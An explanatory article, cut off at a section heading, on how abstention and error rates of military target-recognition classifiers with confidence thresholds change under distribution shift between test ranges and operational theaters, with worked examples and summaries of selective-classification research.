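# How Abstention Rates of Military Recognition Systems Change Between Test Ranges and Operational Theaters

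## What does a threshold set on test data promise?

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is the use of computers to find and name military targets in sensor data. The data may come from a radar, an infrared camera or an ordinary video camera on an aircraft, ship or vehicle. Most ATR systems assist an analyst, who reviews the results the software selects from far more imagery than a person could search. The recognizer attaches a confidence score to each answer, and engineers set a threshold on that score. The system names the target if the score is at or above the threshold; otherwise, it abstains and passes the case to a person.

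The abstention rate is the share of cases that go to a person in this way. Engineers choose the threshold using test data, where they know what every vehicle is. The system then uses the same threshold in a theater of operations, where the ground, the weather and the enemy's equipment may all differ from the test. Both the abstention rate and the error rate among the named targets may therefore change. How well the test figures apply in the theater depends on exactly what the test established.

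### From an image to a declaration

Recognition has two stages. In *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of work on synthetic aperture radar (SAR, which builds up an image of the ground), these are detection, which finds regions of a large image that may hold a target, and classification, which identifies the object in each region. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter, describes the same basic design for military systems generally. A prescreener lists suspicious spots, and a classifier rejects the false ones and assigns the rest to categories. Each region that reaches the classifier is a candidate.

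A tank that the prescreener misses never becomes a candidate, so it counts as neither a declaration nor an abstention. A prescreener that passes only very strong detections also leaves the classifier with easier candidates. An abstention rate is therefore hard to interpret without the prescreener setting used to produce it.

If the classifier is a neural network, it produces one number for each class it can recognize, for example tank, truck and armored personnel carrier. A function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1, say 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. The classifier picks the class with the largest number (here, tank), and that number can serve as the confidence score. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) calls this score the softmax response. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024)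 proposes other scores, which use the margin between the network's outputs before softmax. A recognizer that compares the image with stored templates can use the difference between the best match and the runner-up.

A score of 0.85 may not mean an 85% chance of being right, because, as *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out, that reading usually assumes that all the classes are equally common and that the training data resemble the data at hand. A threshold can still work when the scores aren't true probabilities, but they must rank the answers most likely to be right at the top.

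Military testers call the decision to supply a label a declaration, and they call an abstention a "non-declaration". A declaration need not be fully specific, so a system may declare a T-72 tank without naming the version. In a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion*, Mindrup (2005) added a non-declared class for cases with a high probability of misclassification, because mistaking a hostile for a friend, or a friend for a hostile, can cost lives. According to *An informative confidence metric for ATR* (2003), from Sandia National Laboratories, most researchers had concentrated on making declarations and had overlooked the need to attach a clear measure of reliability to each one.

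### Coverage, abstention and error

Three rates describe a system with a threshold:

- coverage = declarations ÷ candidates
- abstention rate = abstentions ÷ candidates = 1 − coverage
- selective error = wrong declarations ÷ declarations

Selective error has a different denominator from the other two because it excludes the candidates on which the system abstained, however badly the system would have done on them.

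In the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv, f(x) is the class that the recognizer assigns to image x, and g(x) is 1 if the score of x reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the expected value E[g(x)]. Selective error is E[ℓ·g(x)] ÷ E[g(x)], where ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Both expectations are over a population of images, and the guarantee discussed below depends on which population.

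Suppose a baseline test yields 10,000 candidates. The sensor has a clear view of 80% of them, and something such as foliage, dust or another vehicle obscures the other 20%. At the chosen threshold, the system declares 90% of the clear candidates, and 1% of those declarations are wrong. It declares 40% of the obscured candidates, and 11% of those declarations are wrong.

| View | Candidates | Declarations | Abstentions | Wrong declarations | Selective error |
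|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8,000 | 7,200 | 800 | 72 | 1% |
| Obscured | 2,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 88 | 11% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 160 | 2% |

Coverage is 80%, the abstention rate is 20% and selective error is 2%. The 2% is an average, and the rate is much higher for obscured targets, which make up a tenth of the declarations but more than half of the errors. All 160 wrong declarations are confident errors, meaning that their scores cleared the threshold and the system named a target instead of asking a person.

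### What moving the threshold does

Raising the threshold either reduces coverage or leaves it unchanged. It usually also lowers selective error, because it removes the least confident answers. But if a recognizer gives its highest scores to a certain kind of mistake, a higher threshold removes correct answers and keeps those mistakes.

If the system refused every obscured candidate in the baseline, it would make 7,200 declarations with 72 errors, for a coverage of 72% and a selective error of 1%. No single threshold is likely to achieve this, because the score does not measure whether a view is obscured, and some obscured candidates score higher than some clear ones. A threshold high enough to exclude every obscured candidate would therefore also exclude some clear ones.

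Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the trade on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten everyday classes. Their network had a forced-choice accuracy of 93.5%, which is its accuracy when it must answer every time. They used about 5,000 photographs to set a threshold for each of several error limits and another 5,000 or so to check the result:

| Error limit | Coverage | Abstention rate | Selective error |
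|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 21.4% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 15.3% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 6.8% | 3.8% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 2.2% | 5.7% |

Tightening the error limit from 6% to 1% reduced coverage by about 19 points. Coverage was much lower on CIFAR-100, a harder collection with a hundred classes, where a 2% limit left it at 21% and the network abstained on almost four in five photographs. An error limit alone does not indicate how much work people will have to do.

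In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare real systems with an ideal one whose score ranks all its right answers above its wrong ones. With a forced-choice accuracy of 93.5%, the ideal system could declare 93.5% of the photographs without error. The real network, at almost the same coverage, was wrong on 3.8% of its declarations. Rabanser and Papernot attribute such shortfalls partly to scores that rank the answers badly, and partly to ambiguous images and the limits of the model.

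### How engineers choose a threshold

One way to set a threshold is to assign a penalty to each outcome. Liang and colleagues restate a classical result from 1970. If the penalty for abstaining is some fraction of the penalty for an error, the best rule is to declare only when the chance of error is below that fraction. For example, if the penalty for abstaining is one-fiftieth of the penalty for an error, the system should declare only when its chance of being wrong is below 2%. This rule requires true probabilities, which the scores seldom provide, and someone must decide how serious a misidentified vehicle is relative to a few minutes of an analyst's time. Geifman and El-Yaniv consider such penalties hard to set in many applications.

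They start from an error limit instead. The user sets the highest acceptable selective error and the acceptable risk, δ, that the guarantee is false. The procedure then needs a labelled sample, a set of cases whose true identities have been established independently of the system.

1. Sort the sample by confidence score and take the score in the middle as a trial threshold.
2. Count the declarations, n, and the wrong ones, e, that this threshold gives on the sample.
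3. Compute an upper bound, b, on the true selective error.
4. If b is below the limit, try a lower threshold, to gain coverage. If it is not, try a higher one.
5. Halve the remaining range and repeat, for k rounds in all, where k is the base-2 logarithm of the sample size, rounded up.

The third step carries the guarantee. An observed error rate may be low through luck, so the procedure asks how high the true rate could be before a result this good became very improbable. If the true rate is b, the number of errors in n independent declarations follows a binomial distribution, the same one that governs coin tosses. The bound is the b that solves

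sum over j = 0 to e of C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ ÷ k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer. Dividing δ by k pays for the fact that the procedure tries k thresholds and so has k chances to be lucky.

In the baseline, the system makes 8,000 declarations on a sample of 10,000, and 160 are wrong, a measured selective error of 2%. A sample of this size needs 14 rounds, so with δ at 0.001 the guaranteed upper bound on selective error is about 2.7%. An engineer who needs a guarantee of 2% has to raise the threshold and accept more abstentions.

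Smaller samples support much weaker claims. If a system makes 100 declarations at one fixed threshold without an error, we can conclude only that its true error rate is below about 6.7%, at the same δ. Lowering that bound to under 2% would take 342 declarations without an error. This constrains military systems because collecting data is often the main cost of developing them, according to *Definitions and Performance Measures*.

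Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the guarantee on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet collection. For every error limit they report, the selective error on the held-out photographs stayed below the computed bound. But the guarantee applies to the average error, not to each declaration. With a 2% cutoff, the pricing rule would refuse any single declaration with an 11% chance of error. An error limit lets such declarations through as long as enough easy ones offset them, as happens in the baseline.

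A commander may well want to cap abstentions too, which the error limit does not do. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, a dissertation at the same Air Force institute, set a maximum allowable rejection level alongside acceptable error rates. Laine found that performance was sensitive to both, and also to the prior probabilities, meaning how common each kind of target is.

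### The condition, and the test range

The theorem of Geifman and El-Yaniv requires the labelled sample to consist of independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the system will meet later. "Distribution" here means what turns up and how often. In the baseline it includes the 80/20 split between clear and obscured views, the mix of vehicles, and how each vehicle looks to the sensor. If the field has a different distribution, the theorem does not apply there. The same condition applies to the matching bound on coverage that Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) derive in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*. Liang and colleagues observe that most earlier methods for setting thresholds rest on the same assumption.

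Whether a threshold set on test data still holds depends on where the system is used. On a test range, the testers choose the site, put known vehicles on it (sometimes rented foreign ones, with paid drivers), and record the truth: each vehicle's type, position and condition, along with the weather, the time of day, the angle of the sun, and the position and mode of the sensor. Image analysts still have to judge which pixels belong to a vehicle and which to the bush in front of it, so *Definitions and Performance Measures* prefers the term "expert opinion".

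Independence is doubtful even on the test range. Scorers usually count the same vehicle in two images as two targets, so 10,000 candidates may come from a few dozen vehicles on a few days. The binomial formula assumes 10,000 independent samples, so its bound would probably be too optimistic.

In a theater, the enemy picks the vehicles and where to put them, and has every reason to hide them or set out decoys, while no one controls the weather. *Definitions and Performance Measures* lists reasons why test results may fail to carry over, including changes in enemy tactics and dead bugs on the window in front of an infrared sensor. Designers cannot test everything. *Automatic target recognition (ATR) evaluation theory* (2000) describes the range of possible data for military targets as enormous, whereas engineers understand the range well in breast cancer detection and the reading of printed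 characters. Researchers try to cover part of the military range with tests under both "standard" and "extended" operating conditions, which the most popular radar data set, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), supports. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, 2020) compares recognizers under both.

According to the textbook chapter, a particular threshold setting on an operational system gives no assurance of a particular level of performance on new data. The theater also lacks the record of what each target was, which made the test possible. A crew there can compare its rates of declaration and abstention with the baseline's 80% and 20%, but it cannot count its wrong declarations until someone finds out by other means what the targets were.

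## Why does the same threshold give different coverage and error elsewhere?

Coverage and error change between the test range and the theater because both are averages over all the candidates that appear, and different candidates appear in the theater. The recognizer and the threshold stay the same, so an image that scores 0.85 on the range would get the same score and label in the theater.

### The same formulas under two distributions

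P is the test distribution and Q is the field distribution. As before, g(x) is 1 for a declaration and ℓ is 1 for a wrong label.

| | On the range | In the theater |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | E_P[g(x)] | E_Q[g(x)] |
| Selective error | E_P[ℓ·g(x)] ÷ E_P[g(x)] | E_Q[ℓ·g(x)] ÷ E_Q[g(x)] |

Only the subscript differs. Liang and colleagues define the rates under shift this way and allow Q to contain classes that are not on the recognizer's list.

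Coverage depends only on the images, so a crew can calculate it from the system's log. Selective error also depends on ℓ, which the log doesn't record.

It helps to sort the candidates into groups, such as clear and obscured views. For each group, let w be its share of all candidates, c the share of the group that the system declares, and e the share of those declarations that are wrong. Then:

- coverage = sum of w·c
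- selective error = sum of w·c·e ÷ sum of w·c

In the baseline example, the clear views have w = 0.8, c = 0.9 and e = 0.01, and the obscured views have w = 0.2, c = 0.4 and e = 0.11. Coverage is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, and selective error is 0.016 ÷ 0.80 = 2%.

A new theater can change any of these numbers, or add a group never measured at the range. Coverage depends only on w and c, so e can change by any amount without changing the abstention rate.

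### What can differ in the field

The mildest change is a new mix of familiar cases, which changes w but not c or e. Statisticians call this covariate shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) defines it to mean that a given image has the same chance of being each class in both places, and that any image found in the field could also have occurred in the test. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) uses the term more loosely, applying it to a recognizer trained on photographs of cats and then shown paintings of cats. The classes are the same but the images are new, so c and e may change along with w.

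The frequencies of the classes can also change while each class looks the same as before. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a disease that becomes more or less common but shows itself in the same way. This is usually called label shift or prior probability shift, and it changes the meaning of a score. Suppose tanks and trucks were equally common on the range, and 80% of images of a certain kind showed tanks, so the odds of a tank were 4 to 1. In a theater where trucks outnumber tanks nine to one, the odds for the same kind of image are 4 to 9, so only 31% of these images show tanks. The network still gives them a score of 0.80, because its scores reflect the frequencies on the range. If engineers know the new frequencies, they can correct the score with this same calculation (Bayes' rule) without retraining the network.

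Sometimes the objects and their frequencies stay the same but the scores change, because the sensor renders the objects differently. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) separates this from a change in the objects by adding a variable for the patient's actual anatomy, which no one observes directly. The paper calls it acquisition shift when a new scanner changes how the anatomy turns into an image, and manifestation shift when a disease affects the anatomy differently. Both produce unfamiliar images, and it may be impossible to tell from the images alone which has occurred. In the group formula, either can change c and e while w stays the same.

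Finally, the field may contain objects of a class that the recognizer has never seen. The recognizer can only answer with a name from its list, so every declaration it makes about such an object is wrong, and e is 1 for these objects. Heng and Soh call this semantic shift. Liang and colleagues call the objects "label-shifted", a term that is easy to confuse with the change in class frequencies. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) uses "blind spots" for any inputs that occur in the field but had no chance of occurring in training. The paper's example is a model trained on lung scans from before 2019, none of which showed signs of COVID-19.

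An experiment on text shows how much the kind of shift matters. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for classifiers that sort short requests by purpose, aiming for a selective error of at most 10%. When requests that fitted no category rose to 30% of the traffic, the old threshold gave a selective error of 24.7%. Priye and colleagues then weighted the calibration cases to match the new frequencies and chose a new threshold. Selective error fell to 6.5%, at 45.5% coverage, when they used the exact frequencies. When they had to estimate the frequencies, it was 13.3%, still above the 10% limit, at 68.7% coverage.

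Another simulation kept the requests the same but made some confident correct answers wrong. Weighting the inputs can't help because they haven't changed. The scores haven't changed either, so the old threshold gives the same abstention rate. At a severity of 5%, new labels brought selective error down to 8.7%, but coverage fell to about half. At 10%, no run found a threshold that passed the test, and the system abstained on everything.

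### Three theaters

The baseline system can go to three imaginary theaters with its threshold unchanged, meeting 10,000 candidates in each.

In theater A, only 40% of views are clear and 60% are obscured. The system handles each kind of view exactly as it did on the range.

| View | Candidates | Declarations | Abstentions | Wrong declarations | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4,000 | 3,600 | 400 | 36 | 1% |
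| Obscured | 6,000 | 2,400 | 3,600 | 264 | 11% |
| All | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 | 300 | 5% |

The abstention rate doubles from 20% to 40%, yet selective error rises from 2% to 5%. The system abstains on most of the obscured views, but it still declares 2,400 of them, up from 800, and 11% of those declarations are wrong.

Theater B has the same mix of views as the range, but a tenth of the candidates are a new type of vehicle that resembles a known one. The system declares a label for these vehicles 80% of the time, and the label is always wrong.

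| Vehicles | Candidates | Declarations | Abstentions | Wrong declarations | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known types | 9,000 | 7,200 | 1,800 | 144 | 2% |
| New type | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 800 | 100% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 944 | 11.8% |

The abstention rate is 20%, the same as on the range, but selective error is almost six times as high. The crew could not detect this change by counting declarations. The abstention rates match exactly because the example assumes that the system declares the new type at the same rate as the average known vehicle. If it declared 60% of the new vehicles, abstention would rise only to 22%, and selective error would still be high, at 9.5%.

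In theater C, a different sensor setting lowers every score but doesn't change the labels or the order of the scores. If 2,000 candidates that would have cleared the threshold on the range now fall below it, the system declares only its 6,000 highest-scoring candidates, and abstention is 40%, as in theater A.

These are the same declarations that a higher threshold would have produced with the original setting. Rabanser and Papernot point out that, more generally, rescaling scores without changing their order leaves selective accuracy unchanged at any given coverage. Selective error in theater C is therefore the same as in the test data at 60% coverage. The baseline example doesn't give that figure, but 1% would be reasonable. At that rate, 60 declarations would be wrong. The other 100 errors would be among the 2,000 answers that the system no longer declares. Those answers had only just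 cleared the threshold, and their error rate would be 5%.

A real change of sensor would probably disturb the order a little. Rabanser and Papernot point out that even dividing all of a network's outputs by the same number can do so, if the confidence score is the largest softmax value. Take two images and three classes:

| Outputs before softmax | Score | Score after halving the outputs |
|---|---|---|
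| 3, 2, −10 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The image in the bottom row has the higher score before the halving and the lower score after it. In this example, the margin between the two largest outputs, which Liang and colleagues prefer as a score, ranks the images in the same order before the halving (margins of 1 and 2) and after it (0.5 and 1).

Side by side, the range and the three theaters look like this:

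| | Abstention rate | Selective error | Wrong declarations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 20% | 2% | 160 |
| Theater A | 40% | 5% | 300 |
| Theater B | 20% | 11.8% | 944 |
| Theater C | 40% | 1% | 60 |

At an abstention rate of 20%, the error rate is 2% in one place and 11.8% in another. At 40%, it is 5% in one place and 1% in another. A crew that treated a stable abstention rate as a sign of safety would trust the system in theater B and worry about it in theater C, even though it makes about sixteen times as many wrong declarations in theater B.

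### Why the abstention rate does not fix the error

The examples reflect how the two rates are defined. For each score s, let q(s) be the proportion of field candidates that receive it and a(s) the share of those candidates that the recognizer labels correctly. The abstention rate is the sum of q(s) over all scores below the threshold. Selective error is the average of 1 − a(s) over the candidates scoring at or above it. Because the abstention rate doesn't depend on a(s), the crew cannot use it to rule out any value of a(s) above the threshold, however precisely they measure it.

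The crew can infer selective error from the abstention rate if they assume what caused the rate to change. The system abstains on 10% of clear views and 60% of obscured ones. If only the mix of these views had changed, an abstention rate of 40% would mean that 40% of the views were clear and that selective error was 5%. If instead a sensor setting had lowered all the scores without changing their order, the same abstention rate would imply a selective error of 1%. Both calculations are sound, but the crew cannot determine from the log which assumption to make.

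Garg and colleagues prove that examining the field images, as well as counting abstentions, does not in general help to determine a recognizer's accuracy in the field. Suppose an investigator has perfect knowledge of the labelled test distribution and of the images in the field, but has no field labels. If the recognizer could be anything, the investigator can determine its forced-choice accuracy in the field only if some assumption about the shift, together with this knowledge, fixes the probability of each class for each image. Without such an assumption, several different accuracies fit everything the investigator knows.

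This example uses vehicles in place of the two overlapping bell curves in their illustration. A test range has 5,000 tanks and 5,000 trucks, and 90% of the tanks and 10% of the trucks produce a tank-like image. The system declares "tank" for every tank-like image and abstains on the rest. It makes 5,000 declarations, of which 500 are wrong, so selective error is 10%.

In the theater, only 2,600 of 10,000 images are tank-like, and abstention rises from 50% to 74%. There are at least two explanations:

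- The mix of images has changed, but a tank-like image is still a tank nine times out of ten. The system then makes 260 wrong declarations, and selective error is 10%.
- Tanks are now rarer, with 2,000 tanks and 8,000 trucks, and each class looks the same as before. The tanks produce 1,800 tank-like images and the trucks produce 800. Selective error is 31%.

The images, scores and abstention rate are the same in both cases, but the correct error estimate depends on which explanation is right. If the first is right, the correct weight for each test case is the new frequency of its image divided by the old one. For tank-like images that is 0.26 ÷ 0.5 = 0.52, which turns the 500 test errors into 260. If the second is right, the correct weight is the new frequency of the case's class divided by the old one. For trucks that is 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6, which turns the same 500 errors into 800.

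More field images, without labels, would not be enough to determine the right threshold. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a method related to abstention, in which a classifier returns several possible labels when it is unsure. The paper constructs two fields with the same images but different true labels, so that one field needs a more cautious threshold than the other. A method that sees no field labels must treat the two alike. To be safe in both, it has to return more labels than necessary in one of them, even with unlimited images. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) makes a similar point about training a classifier. If two places differ only in how the images should be labelled, labelled data from one and unlabelled data from the other are not enough to choose the right model.

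These are worst-case results, and Han and colleagues note that methods without field labels can work when the shift has a known structure. Whether a user can rely on such methods depends on how much structure the user can reasonably assume. Garg and colleagues point out that networks calibrated on one set of data are seldom calibrated on data from somewhere else, so a user usually can't assume that answers with a score of 0.85 are right 85% of the time in the field. If the scores were still true probabilities there, anyone could compute selective error from the log by averaging 1 minus the score over all declarations.

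Garg and colleagues propose estimating error from something close to an abstention rate. They choose a separate threshold so that the share of test cases scoring below it equals the forced-choice error on the test. The share of field cases below the same threshold is then the estimate of forced-choice error in the field. On a range of image and text collections, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The method works when scores fall along with accuracy, and Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts. In theater C the estimated error would rise, although every label is the same as before. In theater B the estimate would stay the same if the new vehicle's scores were spread like those of the known ones, although forced-choice error would have risen sharply.

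Kalai and Kanade obtain a guarantee by assuming more. In their setting for classification, a single rule gives the true class of every image, both in training and in the field, and the rule belongs to a family that the designer knows. Their algorithm also looks at the unlabelled field cases before it decides where to abstain. It considers every rule in the family that agrees with the training labels, and it picks the abstentions that minimize the worst loss any of those rules could imply. The expected loss is at most

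(cost of abstaining) × (distance between P and Q) + (a term that shrinks as training data grow)

The distance is total variation, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If a tenth of the field data lies in blind spots and the rest resembles the training data, the loss from the shift is at most a tenth of the penalty for abstaining, the same as if the system abstained on exactly the blind-spot cases. A fixed threshold has no such guarantee, because the crew applies it to each case without considering the rest of the field data.

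Even knowing the distance between the distributions would not be enough to determine the error. The distance is 0.4 for theater A, if no clear view looks like an obscured one, and only 0.1 for theater B, yet selective error rises by 3 points in theater A and by almost 10 in theater B. The distance does set a limit, because the share of all candidates that the system wrongly declares cannot change by more than the distance. That share rises from 1.6% to 9.4% in theater B, where the limit is 10 points, and from 1.6% to 3% in theater A, where the limit is 40.

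### Why confidence can stay high on unfamiliar inputs

The Theater B example assumes that a recognizer can give a vehicle it has never seen a score as high as those it gives to known vehicles. This can happen because softmax compares the classes only with one another, so a vehicle that matches every class poorly can still get a high top score, and the system may not abstain. Outputs of 3, 1 and 1 give a top score of 0.79, and so do the much lower outputs of −7, −9 and −9 that an unknown vehicle might produce. Because the scores must add up to 1 over the known classes, evidence that a vehicle isn't a truck raises the score for tank even when the vehicle is neither.

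There is also a mathematical reason why scores can be high far from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from a very common component, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The argument goes as follows:

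1. For any given input, some units are on and the others output zero. As long as that pattern holds, the whole network reduces to multiplying the input by fixed numbers and adding constants.
2. The patterns divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries.
3. Start from any input and multiply it by larger and larger numbers. There are only finitely many regions, so at some point the input enters one that it never leaves.
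4. From then on, each class's output changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes have exactly the same rate, the gap between the largest output and the others grows without limit.
5. Softmax turns a growing gap into a top score that approaches 1.

Suppose the outputs in that last region are 2, 1 and 0, giving a top score of 0.67, and that they grow in proportion to the input. An input five times as large gives outputs of 10, 5 and 0 and a score of 0.993, and one ten times as large gives a score above 0.9999. The theorem covers almost every direction in the space of inputs and needs only a mild condition on the network's weights. No threshold below 1 can reject all such inputs, since some multiple of almost any input will score above it. Dividing the outputs by a constant doesn't help either, because a still larger multiple will exceed the threshold.

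Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image cannot be multiplied indefinitely. The theorem is better evidence about the design of these networks, which contain nothing that forces the score down as inputs become less familiar, than about the score that a particular unfamiliar vehicle will get.

Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, which bases its outputs on the distance to stored training examples, gives every class nearly the same score when the input is far from all of them. With three classes, each would score about a third, so a system with a threshold of 0.85 would abstain. They also suggest training an ordinary network on noise images and penalizing high confidence on them. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative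 Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose score is designed to overwhelm those of the original classes as the input moves away from the training data.

These remedies rely on distance from the training data, and the vehicle in theater B is close to that data because it looks like something the recognizer knows. Heng and Soh's analysis shows why this case is hard. They prove that the best possible confidence score ranks each input by how common such inputs are among the recognizer's right answers, divided by how common they are among its wrong ones. Both quantities depend on what is in the field. A look-alike adds wrong answers in the region where the recognizer used to be right, so a score that ranked answers well on the range may no longer do so. If the theater held equal numbers of the new vehicle and the known type it resembles, and the sensor could not tell them apart, declarations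 of the known type in that region would be right about half the time. No score computed from the image could separate the two, so the recognizer could avoid the errors only by abstaining on both.

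## What have experiments on image classifiers found?

In experiments on abstention under distribution shift, researchers usually sort the test images by confidence score, compute the selective error at every possible coverage, and compare the resulting curves. These curves show how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, but not how many new images an old threshold would let through. Every point on a curve has its own threshold, which the researchers pick after seeing the scores. A few studies from 2026 applied an old threshold unchanged to new images and counted the abstentions.

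### The gap to an ideal classifier

Rabanser and Papernot define the gap between a real system and an ideal one as the ideal system's selective accuracy minus the real system's at the same coverage. Once coverage c exceeds the forced-choice accuracy a, the ideal system's selective accuracy is a ÷ c. Suppose corruption lowers forced-choice accuracy to 70%. At 80% coverage, even the ideal system is right on only 87.5% of its declarations, so a real system that is right on 80% has a gap of 7.5 points. The gap excludes the other 12.5 points of error because no ranking could have avoided them.

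They prove that the gap cannot exceed a sum of five terms:

gap ≤ ambiguous images + limits of the model + ranking error + sampling noise + residual

The residual covers imperfect training and distribution shift. The part due to shift is at most the largest gap between the test and field averages of any function in a chosen family. Because this is only an upper limit and the terms can overlap (a larger model often improves both accuracy and ranking), an engineer can't use the formula to attribute three points of a system's shortfall to shift and two to bad ranking.

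To test the effect of artificial damage, Rabanser and Papernot used CIFAR-10C, which applies fifteen corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and low contrast, to the CIFAR-10 test photographs at five levels of severity. They pooled all fifteen at each level. For a natural shift they used Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, in which the test images come from a different hospital system than the training images. The gap widened as the corruption grew more severe, and also when the hospital system changed. They conclude that classifiers under shift become confidently wrong and that abstention no longer isolates the easy images. They show these results as curves, without stating the size of the gap. Because they chose a new threshold for each coverage level, the experiments are evidence that ranking suffers under shift, but they don't show what happens to the abstention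 rate.

On unshifted photographs from CIFAR-100, rescaling the scores hardly reduced the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it the most, because averaging changes how the answers rank by score.

### Do better scores survive the shift?

A better score should help if the ranking is the problem. Liang and colleagues compared the softmax score with the margin between the two largest outputs, using EVA, a large network with a forced-choice accuracy of 88.8% on ImageNet. They added two kinds of shifted images to the clean ones: ImageNet pictures with nineteen types of corruption at medium severity, and pictures of objects outside ImageNet's thousand classes. They measured the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the selective error averaged over a range of coverage levels. The table gives this area for coverage up to 10%, where only the most confident answers remain,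 and for all coverage levels.

| Test images | Softmax, up to 10% | Margin, up to 10% | Softmax, all levels | Margin, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.2% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Clean and corrupted | 4.5% | 0.2% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Clean and new classes | 13.1% | 1.0% | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| All three | 5.2% | 0.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |

When the test images included new classes, the softmax score's average error was 13.1% for coverage up to 10% and 7.5% for coverage up to 50%, so raising the threshold beyond some point made the remaining declarations less accurate. The bottom row looks milder mainly because new classes make up less than 2% of its images, compared with about a quarter in the third row, judging by the sizes of the collections. The proportion in a theater is unlikely to match either.

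Across all coverage levels, the margin's advantage is 1.0 points on clean images and 1.2 points when corrupted images are added, so little of it comes from handling shift. EVA's softmax scores already ranked answers poorly on clean images, and the margin corrected that.

The margin's advantage over softmax mostly disappeared on a more natural shift. Liang and colleagues also tested a network that identifies animals in wildlife camera photographs, first on images from the camera sites used in training, then with many more images from other sites added. With the new sites included, the average error over all coverage levels was 10.0% for the margin and 10.1% for softmax, almost the same as at the old sites alone. For coverage up to 10%, softmax did better, at 1.4% against 1.8%. New camera sites are more like a new theater than digital noise is, so this result deserves at least as much weight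 as the ImageNet table.

Scores designed to detect unfamiliar images did badly on the wildlife photographs. One of them, the energy score, averaged 36% error at coverage up to 10%. A recognizer can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so unfamiliarity is a poor predictor of error when most of the classes are known.

In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) tested 84 ready-made ImageNet networks to see how common EVA's fault is. They found many whose confidence scores ranked answers far worse than their accuracy would suggest. Dividing each network's outputs by a measure of their overall size and taking the largest result as the score removed the fault, and the gains persisted under distribution shift. This study also compared rankings. Liang and colleagues report that Cattelan and Silva found, in separate work, that existing detectors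 of unfamiliar images were not good enough for deciding when to abstain on shifted data.

Heng and Soh built scores that approximate their best possible ranking. Nobody knows how common a given image is among a recognizer's right and wrong answers, so they use distances instead, in three steps:

1. Run the recognizer on labelled training images and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
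2. For a new image, measure the distance to each set, using the network's internal description of the image.
3. Give a higher score to images that lie closer to the first set than to the second.

They then add the margin to this score. With EVA, on test sets that mix clean and shifted images, the averages over all coverage levels were:

| Test images | Softmax | Margin | Distance and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
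| Clean | 3.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Clean and corrupted | 6.4% | 5.5% | 5.1% |
| Clean and sketches | 8.2% | 5.9% | 5.5% |

The distances add almost nothing on clean images and about 0.4 points under shift. That may explain why a distance signal didn't help in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), which tested it on clean CIFAR-10 photographs. When Gogulapati added distance to two confidence scores, the chance that the combined score ranked a random error below a random correct answer fell from 92% to 88%. His distance was also cruder, since it ignored the wrong answers. He fixed thresholds in advance, with a guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's, but he tested them only on clean images and says the guarantee doesn't extend to arbitrary shift.

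Heng and Soh's other measure rescales the average error so that 0 means an ideal ranking and 1 means a random one. EVA's softmax score got 0.26 on clean images, 0.32 with sketches added and 0.22 with corrupted images added, so by this measure corruption did not harm the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot's gap did grow with corruption, but it isn't rescaled in this way and can grow simply because there are more errors to misplace. Heng and Soh's test sets also contain clean images, so a score can do better just by ranking corrupted images below clean ones. That would not be possible in a theater where every image is hazy.

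In all of these comparisons, the threshold is chosen afterwards. Liang and colleagues state that they measure only the potential of each score and leave the choice of threshold, and of the data for setting it, to future work. In theater C, the abstention rate changed even though the ranking was perfectly preserved.

### Groups that lose when the average gains

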